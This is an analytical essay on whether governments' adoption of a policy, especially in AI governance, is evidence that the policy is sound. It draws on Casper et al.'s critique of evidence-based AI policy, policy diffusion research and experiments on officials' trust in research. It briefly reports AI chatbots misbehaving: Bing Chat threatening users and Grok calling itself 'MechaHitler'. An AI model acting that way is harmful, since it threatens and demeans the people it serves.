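Demands for more evidence can be part of how ideas get screened out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines arguments against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Several members of Congress had objected in a letter that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties, and Newsom said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Casper and his colleagues put the letter next to two older statements and ask readers to guess which is which. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in a 1990 paper, Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action.

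The resemblance proves less than it seems to, because someone who was right that the evidence is thin would say the same thing. The US Surgeon General had already reported by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas Casper and his co-authors accept that there are critical uncertainties about the future of AI. They also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single group.

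Their better argument is that companies hold the evidence governments are waiting for. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. If governments can't regulate companies until they have evidence, and companies don't have to produce it, governments may wait forever. The paper therefore separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. Missing evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a reason to require developers to register their largest systems, document the risks and report incidents, because those rules produce evidence. One objection is that paperwork burdens developers and may lead to heavier regulation later. Casper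 and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome of these things, and that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers to adopt them.

A simple way to test people who demand evidence is to see whether they demand as much for policies they like. A politician who wants proof of harm before regulating AI models, but backs a subsidy for AI data centres based on a forecast, is screening policies by whether they already like them.

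### Trust in the messenger

Policy entrepreneurs need credibility, which Mintrom lists among their typical attributes, together with ambition, sociability and tenacity. Credibility matters most when the reader cannot check the content. A minister with half an hour to read a forty-page report can't work out whether its estimate of future computing costs is any good, so she asks her adviser about the institute that wrote it. The adviser thinks well of the institute, so the minister accepts the estimate. Other ministries then accept it because she did.

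This is often sensible, and most patients treat their doctors the same way. But it means the minister's decision can be only as informative as the institute's judgement. Suppose the institute endorses 60% of the sound proposals it examines and 20% of the unsound ones, and the ministry adopts one in ten of the proposals the institute endorses and no others. The ministry then adopts 6% of the sound proposals examined and 2% of the unsound ones, a ratio of 3, so an outsider who hears about an adoption should raise their estimate that the proposal is sound from 40% to 67%. But an outsider who had already heard about the endorsement was already at 67% and should stay there. Since think tanks publicise their endorsements, most people who follow AI policy closely already know about the endorsement when they hear about the adoption.

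Trust also depends on what readers know about the messenger. One of the calls for evidence that Casper and his co-authors criticise is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They report that five of its seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Those five included a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had affiliations it did not list. The omission matters for readers who were relying on the names, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and anyone who reads the argument can judge it directly. Experiments can test how much names sway officials in practice.

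### Simplicity

An idea has to pass through many people before it becomes policy. A researcher writes a paper, a staff member reduces it to a page, a minister reduces the page to two sentences in a speech, and an agency turns the speech into something inspectors can check. An idea that comes with a number is much more likely to make it into the one-page version than one that depends on a subtle distinction.

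Some proposed AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Casper and his co-authors agree with critics that this can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but they defend it because it may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate the risks themselves. They also describe how ease of measurement affects what researchers work on. Explicit prejudice in a language model is easy to spot, and developers can train the model not to express it, but the model may still show prejudice in subtler ways, such as in the words it associates with a group.

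Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that good safety work can be harmful. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem with it. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on illegible problems, which don't delay the release because leaders can't see them. Dai concludes that the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible, even more valuable than solving problems directly. His follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples that include people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good and the concentration of power that very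 advanced AI might make possible.

Many of the comments on Dai's post attack the assumption that leaders will delay releasing AI systems with visible problems. One commenter notes that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Others expect competition to push companies into releasing systems with serious, visible problems. These objections weaken the argument but don't defeat it, because it depends only on visible problems delaying a release more than invisible ones do. Dai raises another objection, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Work on a legible problem can build the skills needed for a less legible one, as when researchers learn to align today's models before trying to align much more capable ones.

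Legibility also affects what adoption reveals about a proposal. Suppose half of all unsound proposals have a flaw that officials can see, such as an impossible budget, and half have a flaw they can't see, such as a bad effect on the AI race ten years later. Officials adopt 20% of sound proposals, 4% of those with a visible flaw and 20% of those with a hidden one. They therefore adopt 12% of unsound proposals overall. Sound proposals are about 1.7 times as likely to be adopted, so adoption raises confidence that a proposal is sound from 40% to 53%. But five-sixths of the unsound proposals they adopt have hidden flaws. Adoption is good evidence that a proposal's budget adds up, but it doesn't help distinguish a sound proposal from one that would have a bad effect on the AI race, because officials adopt both at the same rate.

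### Convenience for a coalition

Some ideas get adopted because people who disagree can all support them. In 2016 the political scientists Béland and Cox called such ideas coalition magnets and gave sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity as examples. These ideas are ambiguous enough to attract groups with different interests, and policy entrepreneurs use that ambiguity. Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, summarise how a coalition magnet forms. Entrepreneurs present an idea in a new way, important people in the policy process make it respectable by endorsing it, and the idea then brings together people who had been opponents or hadn't cared.

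Mohun Himmelweit and Lee use the concept to explain why Germany and South Korea expanded childcare more than England and Japan did. German and Korean politicians presented childcare as a solution to several national problems at once. Such problems can include low birth rates, worker shortages and unequal chances for children. Conservatives and employers could support the policy for their own reasons. Japanese politicians presented childcare mainly as a response to the low birth rate, and English politicians tied it to scattered government priorities that did not form one big problem.

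Between 2010 and 2018, the share of Korean children under three in childcare or early education rose from 38% to 63%, while England's share fell from 40% in 2010 to 38% in 2017. The contrast between Germany and Japan is weaker. Germany's share rose from 17% to 38% between 2005 and 2018, and Japan's rose from 16% to 32%. With only four countries, other explanations are hard to rule out.

Childcare also shows that an idea can attract a broad coalition by being good for several things. But vagueness makes an idea harder to test. If one party supports childcare to raise the birth rate and another to help mothers into work, and the birth rate then falls, the second party can still call the policy a success. A slogan such as "responsible AI" is even vaguer, because it doesn't say what anyone should do. A government's adoption of the slogan is therefore not evidence for any particular rule that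 later carries the name.

A broad coalition can therefore be evidence that a proposal is sound, or no evidence at all. Suppose a proposal needs the support of three parties, and each carefully checks the part that affects its own voters. If each party supports 80% of sound proposals and 50% of unsound ones, and they judge independently, all three support 51% of the sound proposals and 12.5% of the unsound ones. Sound proposals are then 4.1 times as likely to win all three parties' support, so that support raises confidence that a proposal is sound from 40% to 73%. Now suppose the proposal is so vague that each party reads its own wishes into it, and each is 80% likely to support it whether or not it is sound. All three still support it 51% of the time, but their support leaves confidence at 40%.

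"Evidence-based AI policy" may itself be a coalition magnet. Its supporters include legislators, university researchers and a venture capitalist. Casper and his co-authors find that the milestones in the seventeen-author article are very easy to agree with and too vague to use. One milestone is a taxonomy of AI risks, which arguably existed before the article.

In the same paper, Casper and his co-authors checked seven jurisdictions for 15 policies that would produce evidence about AI, as of February 2025. The most widely adopted was an AI governance institute, which Canada, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all had. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Safety researchers, industry ministers and the companies themselves can all welcome an institute before it has reached any conclusions, while the court rule would have obvious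 losers. But an institute is also cheap and quick to set up, so simplicity may explain its popularity as much as coalition politics does.

### The case that adoption tracks quality

In Kingdon's theory, good ideas can have an advantage even though adoption depends on a window opening, because a proposal usually has to survive years of criticism from specialists first. They ask whether it is technically feasible, whether it fits their values, what it would cost, and whether the public and politicians would accept it. Most ideas fade away at this stage. Suppose 60% of sound proposals survive and 30% of unsound ones do. If a window then opens and a rushed minister picks a survivor at random, a sound proposal is still twice as likely to become policy as an unsound one.

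How reassuring this is depends on what the specialists check. Two of Kingdon's tests, values and public tolerance, are about whether people will accept the proposal. Feasibility is closer to soundness, but it is mostly about whether an agency could run the scheme. A reporting rule that an existing regulator could enforce from next month is more feasible than a treaty that needs a new international inspectorate. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the reports would make anyone safer. AI strategy also has few specialists to criticise proposals, and many of them will have read the same papers and talked to each other.

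Peter Haas makes a stronger claim for experts. In a 1992 article he argued that governments facing a technical problem often don't know what is in their own interest, so they turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, and standards for deciding which claims are valid. The experts advise ministers, some join the government, and countries' policies become more alike. One of Haas's main cases was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean in the 1970s and 1980s, where he credited marine scientists and ecologists with persuading governments to control more kinds of pollution.

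Shared standards of validity would make an epistemic community's influence evidence of quality. Marine scientists can measure the mercury in a fish, and a colleague who gets a different result can measure it again. AI strategists have no comparable way to check whether a treaty would slow a race. Without such standards, an epistemic community looks a lot like one of Sabatier's coalitions, except that its members are better qualified.

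### When one government follows another

The best evidence that adoption can track quality comes from research on policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to others. *The politics of policy diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2019) lists the four mechanisms that researchers usually distinguish. In learning, a government adopts a policy because it has seen the policy succeed elsewhere. In imitation, or emulation, it wants to be like the government it copies. In competition, it reacts to what a neighbour's policy does to its own economy. In coercion, a more powerful government or organisation makes it act or stops it from acting.

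In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) say that a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone get burned is learning, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did is imitating. They looked for all four mechanisms in the spread of smoking restrictions across the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. The last column below gives their coefficients as changes in the odds that a city adopts a restriction in a given year.

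| Mechanism | What changes for the city | Change in odds, mechanism tested alone | Change in odds, all four tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Similar local laws cover another 10 percentage points of the state's population | +49% | +38% |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city already has the law | about three times as high | +58% |
| Competition | Many more people live in nearby cities without the law (one standard deviation) | −33% | −26% |
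| Coercion | The state forbids local laws of this kind | −94% | −94% |

Much of what looked like imitation disappeared once Shipan and Volden accounted for learning. The remaining imitation effect faded quickly, falling by almost half when they used conditions two years earlier to predict adoptions, while the learning effect fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities also learned more and imitated less, perhaps because they have more professional staff.

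Only learning makes a later adoption informative in itself about whether a policy works. A city that restricts smoking in restaurants to look like its bigger neighbour would do the same if the restriction were useless. If a city waited only because it feared losing diners to the next town, its eventual adoption may reflect its own view of the policy, but the neighbour's decision just removed an obstacle. Under coercion, one decision sets the policy of many cities. In this study, coercion mostly prevented adoptions because the tobacco industry lobbied states to forbid local laws, and the lack of a restriction in a city that isn't allowed to adopt one is not evidence against the policy.

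A government that learns is different because it can use results that the first adopter didn't have. In the earlier example, one government's adoption raised the chance that an idea was correct from 46% to 50%. Suppose a second government waits for the first one's results, then adopts 60% of the ideas that are correct and 15% of those that aren't. It is four times as likely to adopt an idea if the idea is correct, so its adoption raises the chance from 50% to 80%. A third government's adoption adds much less unless that government looks at something new, such as how the policy worked in the second country.

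It is hard to tell which governments have learned from others. Shipan and Volden had no measure of how well smoking restrictions worked in each city, so they measured the opportunity to learn, using the share of the state's population that local laws already covered. But an information cascade could also make cities more likely to adopt restrictions as that share grew. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by pointing out that cities rarely repealed these laws and that separate studies found them effective. That is good evidence that the restrictions work, but it doesn't show that later cities had looked at that evidence before adopting them.

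Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) has more direct evidence. He studied changes US states made to their children's health insurance programmes between 1998 and 2001, and found that states were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered most when the change would lower costs, and it mattered more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. But the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) points out that politicians may learn from a policy's political success instead of its results. A government that copies a law because it won votes elsewhere hasn't learned whether the law works.

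*Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (Shipan and Volden 2021) argues that states can learn from each other only if they have experiments they can observe, time to learn from them, and the right incentives and expertise. Without learning, bad policies can spread through the other three mechanisms. Its example is the early months of COVID-19. After California told its residents to stay at home in March 2020, 38 states had such orders in just over two weeks. Most experts supported the orders, but nobody had much evidence of how well they would work or what they would cost. Mask mandates spread more slowly, and most states did not have one until August. By then governors could see what had happened elsewhere, and one study had estimated that early mandates in fifteen states prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases.

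The number of states with stay-at-home orders in early April was therefore weak evidence about whether the orders worked. The spread of mask mandates was stronger evidence, but it was not due to learning alone. Shipan and Volden also report that prominent Republicans started to recommend masks in June, which made mandates less politically risky for Republican governors while the evidence was coming in.

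AI policies differ in how well they meet these conditions. If one country requires developers to report serious incidents, others can find out within a year or two how many reports came in, what the rule cost and whether the regulator acted on them. If a second country adopts the rule after looking at those figures, its decision is evidence that the rule is workable. But if a policy is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, a year without one doesn't show whether the policy works. Later governments can learn whether it is affordable and popular, and may adopt it for those reasons without having learned whether it prevents anything.

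## What officials say they value in research, and what experiments show

Officials can learn from research only if they notice it, believe it and act on it. Researchers can ask officials in surveys what would make them trust a study, and can run experiments to test whether officials respond to the study itself or to something else, such as the name on the cover.

### Truth tests and utility tests

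In the 1970s Carol Weiss and her colleagues wrote two-page summaries of 50 studies funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health. They showed the summaries to 155 people who made decisions about mental health, such as federal and state officials and administrators of treatment centres, trying to give each person studies relevant to their job. The readers rated the studies on features such as the quality of the methods, whether the findings suited the political mood or the agency's policy, and whether it was clear what to do next. They also said how likely they would be to rely on the findings if the issue came up. Weiss later described the project to a class at MIT, and the class notes are in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*.

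Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas published the results in 1980. Readers were more willing to rely on a study if they thought it was well done, and if its findings matched their expectations. Weiss and Bucuvalas concluded that officials apply a truth test to decide whether they can trust research, and a utility test to decide whether they can use it.

An official can apply the truth test by looking at a study's methods or by comparing its findings with what she already believes. The comparison is often sensible. An administrator with twenty years of experience doesn't need statistics to doubt a study claiming that a single lecture halves hospital admissions. But a lot depends on whether she makes the comparison as well as checking the methods, or instead of checking them. Suppose her check passes 80% of sound studies and 20% of unsound ones, and her expectations agree with 70% of sound studies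 and 30% of unsound ones, whatever the result of the check:

| How she decides | Sound studies approved | Unsound studies approved | Likelihood ratio of her approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every study and ignores her expectations | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Approves every study that agrees with her, and checks the rest | 94% | 44% | 2.1 |
| Approves only studies that agree with her and pass the check | 56% | 6% | 9.3 |

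Her expectations are fairly good in this example, but using them as a shortcut still roughly halves the ratio. If they were no better than chance, the ratio would fall to 1.5. Mental health administrators at least see how some of their patients do, but officials have had much less chance to check their expectations about advanced AI.

Weiss told the MIT class that she had expected quality to matter a little and agreement with people's beliefs to matter a lot. She was surprised that readers found a study more useful if it challenged their agency's policy. A study that showed what everybody already believed was not news to them. This fits with the finding about expectations, because an official's beliefs can differ from her agency's policy. An administrator who has long suspected that her hospital keeps patients too long will find a study that confirms this both believable and useful. But readers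 meant that these studies were useful for thinking. When a study undermined the accepted ideas of the field, they wanted time to consult and reconsider before changing what they did.

Weiss's later research on DARE, a drug education programme, shows how good research can fail both tests. Police officers visited primary schools for an hour a week to teach children how to refuse drugs, and well over half of US school districts ran the programme. Weiss's team picked four states where researchers had evaluated DARE by random assignment. All the evaluations had found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. The team interviewed decision-makers in four districts in each state. Some trusted their own experience that DARE was working locally, so for them the evaluations failed the truth test. Others had never expected an hour a week to change how teenagers behave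 years later. They valued the programme because the children got to know a police officer, which the evaluations didn't measure, so the evaluations were no use to them.

Many of the districts eventually cut back or dropped DARE, but by then the first evaluations were about eight years old. Weiss thought they did so partly because teenage drug abuse no longer seemed like a crisis. Someone who saw a district drop the programme could easily have overestimated the evaluations' influence.

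Another weakness of the 1980 results is that the officials were predicting their own behaviour. In her 1987 address, Weiss pointed out that commissioning studies and citing evidence lets officials show their colleagues and the public that they are good decision-makers. An official who wants to make that impression will tell an interviewer that quality matters. Officials may also not know what would influence them. When Weiss asked school staff what information they needed for a decision about the curriculum or training, they mostly said student test scores, even when these might be irrelevant.

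Weiss and Weiss (1981), in *Social scientists and decision makers*, compared the 155 decision-makers with 100 social scientists and found that the two groups judged research in much the same ways, which the social scientists had not expected. The decision-makers had read two-page summaries, though, which can reveal a tiny sample or a missing comparison group but not a mistake in the data or an analysis that the researchers ran and left out.

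### Whom legislators say they would listen to about AI

Trust in research on AI depends partly on political party. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 US state legislators to take a survey about AI policy, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. One question asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and, less clearly, to the federal government.

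Academic researchers and think tanks, which the survey treated as one group, came second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans for AI policy in general. On more specific questions the parties agreed, putting them second for ethical and social issues and third for security and economic competitiveness.

Only 129 legislators answered, about 2% of those invited, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest. About 43 of them were Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference between the parties. It also can't show whether legislators would trust a university more than a think tank.

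Jacobson and her colleagues also compared two Colorado bills. In 2021 the state passed a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, ten insurance associations wanted to stop or weaken it, and no academics took part. The vote split along party lines. In 2022 a bill restricting facial recognition won more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics gave evidence, all in favour. They may have reassured Republicans, but the bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill put new duties on a large industry, which opposed it, while the facial recognition bill mostly restricted police and schools, and only two witnesses spoke against it.

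Legislators also interpreted AI through arguments they were already having. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first said that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that this was a problem. The sponsor then argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked, and agreed to drop a requirement that its makers show it to be free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the new version unanimously. The supporters won the vote by giving up the requirement that addressed bias, so the unanimous vote is no evidence that the legislature shared their concern about it.

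Officials who talk about trust can also mean the public's trust in government plans, rather than their own trust in research. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI. One said that everybody on the council felt "we had to have trust to move forward", referring to whether people would trust the state's plans for AI. The members disagreed about industry. One described companies as begging for guardrails, and another warned that the big model developers had enormous influence and their own interests. These nine people all come from one council, so their views are only examples of what officials think.

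### Changing the name on a report

Policy analysts in government have more research to choose from than ever, as Doberstein (2016) notes in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* He wanted to know how much they rely on the name of the source, and he tested this without asking them. He describes the experiment in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*

In experiments by Doberstein, civil servants in British Columbia read excerpts from research by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. One experiment covered the minimum wage and another covered income splitting, which lets couples share income to reduce their tax. Half of the civil servants saw the real authors, and the other half saw the same excerpts with the authors switched at random. Everyone rated each excerpt on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

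An excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage research when it was credited to the institute. When it was credited to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. When Doberstein credited an article by University of Toronto economists to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

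Changing the name had large effects, though they look smaller as percentages than as odds. A rise of nearly 300% in the odds makes them almost four times as high. If 50% of readers would have called the Fraser Institute's excerpt credible under its own name, a little under 80% would have done so under the university's. If 80% would have called the economists' article credible under their own names, 56% would have done so under the think tank's.

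Overall, civil servants rated academics as the most credible, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups. Doberstein repeated and extended the experiment in *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017). According to UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), he found similar results among policy analysts in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland.

The two headline figures are probably near the top of the range, since he describes the differences as only "at times" extraordinarily large. Both think tanks also have well-known politics, and the minimum wage is a classic left-right dispute. A small AI institute that most civil servants have never heard of might gain or lose much less credibility from its name. A survey rating also has no consequences for the reader, so a civil servant who calls a report "somewhat not credible" might read it more carefully if a minister were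 about to act on it.

Other officials may not share this preference for academics. Weiss said in 1987 that legislators can be suspicious of researchers who claim to be objective, because they wonder what the researchers want. They find interest groups easier to deal with because they know what a lobbyist wants and expect each side to point out the other's errors. Weiss added in her MIT talk that lobbyists avoid misleading politicians because they would lose credibility, and that they say exactly which part of a bill should change. One woman Weiss studied in Congress admitted to choosing research by its author and publisher. She ignored sources she thought too liberal, but would listen to the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank.

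Officials may also ignore research from sources they consider credible. In a study of education policy at several sites, the William T. Grant Foundation reports that policymakers took a prestigious source as a sign of quality but often ignored university research. Academics were said to write in arcane language, reach no clear conclusion and publish too late. When findings conflicted, policymakers often turned to an intermediary organisation they trusted. These organisations were better at presenting research clearly, even when it was poor.

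### Getting officials to pay attention

The best-known experiment on attention to AI policy compared stories with facts. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails, which offered a story, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff recorded which offices clicked on links and which registered for or attended a webinar for legislators.

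Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics and emails about competition did equally well. Offices engaged more in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

The 28% and 34% are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Part of the increase may have come from the links. Schiff and Schiff explain in an article about the study that the control email linked to the think tank's website, while the others offered a story or a fact sheet. People may be more likely to click on a fact sheet about AI than on an organisation's home page. This doesn't affect the more interesting comparison, between stories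 and expert information.

The experiment shows that a story gets a think tank legislators' attention about as easily as expert information does. This doesn't mean legislators don't care whether something is true. Williams really was arrested, and his story is evidence that such mistakes happen, though not of how often. The experiment also doesn't show what legislators would have believed after the webinar or how they would have voted.

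Another field experiment tested whether it matters who delivers the research. Guedes-Neto's *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* describes how researchers invited nearly 9,000 national civil servants in Peru, India and Tanzania to receive training on a website that summarises hundreds of randomised trials. Some invitations came from American researchers and others from similar local researchers. The Americans got significantly more responses in Peru, but not in India or Tanzania.

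The researchers also told some randomly chosen civil servants that others in their ministry had already shown interest. Psychologists call this social proof, and it usually makes people more likely to join in, but here it made them less interested. Guedes-Neto suggests that civil servants treat knowledge either as something a ministry shares, so one person's training makes another's less necessary, or as a competitive advantage that is worth less once a colleague has it.

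Hawkins, in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, reports a very similar trial with more than 2,000 Peruvian officials. They strongly preferred invitations from American students to those from Peruvian students, and social proof had no effect. The two trials may be part of the same project, so counting the preference for Americans in Peru as two separate findings would be risky.

These results count against the idea that officials simply do what their colleagues do, but they don't show that officials think for themselves. A civil servant who skips the training because a colleague has already attended may later rely on that colleague's account of what the trials found.

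### Mayors who acted on research

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, followed Brazilian mayors through to a policy decision, which is a more direct measure of influence on policy than clicks or invitations. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, and their elected mayors have real power over local policy. The researchers worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which mayors already knew and which held a convention for new administrations in 2016.

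The experiment covered 1,818 mayors who had confirmed they would attend. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several studies showing that such letters increase payment, and gave the mayors a printed summary. The researchers chose this policy because the evidence was good and the letters were cheap and easy to send. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether their municipality was sending the letters.

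Of the mayors who weren't invited, 32% ran municipalities that sent reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, a large effect for 45 minutes and a leaflet. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the probability by about four points, assuming no uninvited mayors got in. Mayors who couldn't run again were as likely to attend and adopt the letters as those who could, so the hope of re-election doesn't seem to explain either choice.

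Hjort and colleagues consider several explanations for the change. Some mayors may have learned from the session that reminder letters existed, although a third of the control group already used them. The session may also have reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, but then they might have tried other solutions too, and they were no more likely to offer financial incentives for paying. The researchers also found lasting changes in mayors' and their tax officials' beliefs about how well the letters work. The hardest explanation to rule out is that a recommendation from the same people would have worked just as well without any evidence.

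Every mayor at the session heard about a policy that works, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected one that doesn't. Suppose 32% of municipalities would use each of two policies without a session, one based on sound research and one on unsound research. A persuasive session raises use of the sound policy to 42%. If mayors can't tell the difference, a similar session raises use of the unsound one to 42% as well, and adoption is no evidence of soundness. If they are sceptical enough that the unsound one reaches only 34%, the likelihood ratio is 42 ÷ 34, or about 1.24. Adoption should then raise an observer's confidence that a policy is sound from 40% to only 45%, because most municipalities using either policy would have used it without the session.

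Reminder letters are also easy for a mayor to adopt, because they cost little, offend few people and bring in money. A policy on advanced AI that is expensive, or that a powerful company opposes, would face obstacles that better information doesn't remove.

### How much weight officials give to a finding

Hjort and colleagues ran another experiment that comes closer to showing whether officials can tell strong evidence from weak. The participants were 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. They first guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each then had the chance to learn the result of one randomly chosen study from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole. They knew where the study took place and how many children took part, but not what it found.

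The officials had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, under the researchers' assumptions. They gave up more tickets for larger studies and changed their beliefs more after reading them. Their new beliefs usually fell between their first guess and the study's result. Officials who came away with a higher opinion of the programme were willing to pay more for advice on how to run it.

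The officials did not pay more for, or learn more from, studies in developing countries, where incomes are closer to Brazil's, than studies in the United States. That could be a mistake, because a programme's effects may depend on what children would otherwise get. But Hjort and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the officials assumed the American studies were better in ways the description didn't mention.

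About a quarter of officials didn't change their beliefs at all. The rest seemed to respond less to the size of the study than Bayes' rule would require, though Hjort and colleagues call this calculation suggestive because they did not ask the officials how sure they were. The right response also depends on how much the programme's effects vary from place to place. Suppose a mayor expects the programme to raise scores by 4 points in her town, with a standard deviation of 2, and reads that it raised them by 10 points somewhere else. Bayes' rule gives these new estimates, assuming that all the uncertainties follow normal distributions:

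| | After a study of 100 children (standard error 2) | After a study of 2,500 children (standard error 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is the same everywhere | 7.0 points | 9.8 points |
| The effect varies between places (standard deviation 2) | 6.0 points | 6.9 points |

If the effect is the same everywhere, the larger study should move her estimate almost twice as far as the smaller one. If the effect varies from place to place, the larger study should move it only about one and a half times as far, because even a perfect measurement in Michigan would leave her unsure about her own town. An official who seems to undervalue a large study may be allowing for this variation. A government reading a careful study of another country's AI incident reporting rule would have reason for the same caution.

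Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials interpreted results to support what they already thought or reacted differently to good and bad news about the programme, although the data could have missed smaller biases. They add that earlier research on policy professionals, including work by Vivalt and Coville, also found that people change their beliefs substantially when they see evidence. This is more encouraging than the way coalitions attack any study they dislike. But few officials have a political identity that depends on the effects of preschool, and nobody was asking these officials to give up a policy they had campaigned for. They also answered within minutes of seeing the result, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

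### Whether it is a mistake to trust a name

Doberstein thinks it prudent for civil servants to be wary of organisations whose conclusions always match their politics. But he also thinks that civil servants may rely too much on the source and fail to scrutinise academics, who also have biases and sometimes leave inconvenient results unpublished.

Doberstein's experiment can't show whether officials are judging sensibly when they rely on a report's source, because he assigned the names at random. This meant that a university's name was no guide to an excerpt's quality in the experiment, though it may be a good guide elsewhere. Suppose that 60% of university reports on some subject are sound and 30% of think tank reports are. A civil servant who knows only the source should put the odds of soundness at 1.5 for a university report and 0.43 for a think tank report, a 3.5-fold difference. Doberstein's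 largest effect was an almost fourfold difference in the odds of a higher rating. Those are not the odds of soundness, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but people judging sensibly could produce an effect of that size.

The name on a report should matter less to a reader who can check the work. In the same example, suppose a civil servant finds no serious mistakes in either report, and sound reports pass her check four times as often as unsound ones. She should now be 86% confident in the university report and 63% confident in the think tank report, a gap of 23 points instead of 30. If sound reports passed 50 times as often, she should be 99% and 96% confident, and the name would hardly matter. A tax official who can try reminder letters on half the town can check almost that well. A minister can't check a forecast about advanced AI nearly as well, so it makes sense for her to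 care who wrote it, provided the source earned its reputation by being right.

That last condition is hard to meet in AI strategy, because few forecasts can be checked yet. A university or think tank may have earned its reputation in another field, or through clear writing and good connections. Nobody has measured how often reports from different kinds of organisation are sound, so the 60% and 30% could as easily be 45% and 45%.

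Doberstein measured ratings, Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and attendance, and Guedes-Neto measured interest in a training session. Hjort and colleagues measured adoption, but only for a policy with good evidence behind it. An experiment on the likelihood ratio itself would vary the soundness of a report and keep the name on it the same. Half the officials would read a sound report, the other half would read a version with a serious mistake, and the researchers would record how many in each group recommended the policy. This would be fairly easy for a report on the cost of computing power, because the researchers could put a wrong figure in the main calculation. It would be much harder for a report on whether a treaty would slow the AI race, because the researchers would first have to agree on which version was unsound.

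## Whether governments adopt the policies that test best

Governments sometimes test a policy before deciding whether to keep it. Years later, researchers can compare how often officials kept the policies that worked with how often they kept the ones that didn't. Few researchers have done so, because they need a list of tests that includes the failures and have to find out what happened after each one.

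*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) uses such a list from the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that tries to change what people do (pay a bill on time, apply for a police job) by changing how officials write to them. Between 2015 and 2019 the team ran 73 randomised trials with 67 departments in 30 US cities. In one trial, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then counted how many in each group paid within three months. Across all the trials, the new wording raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

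Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking every department whether it still sent the letter or email, and requesting a copy if it did. They counted a nudge as adopted if the city had used at least one of the tested versions since the trial. They got an answer for all 73.

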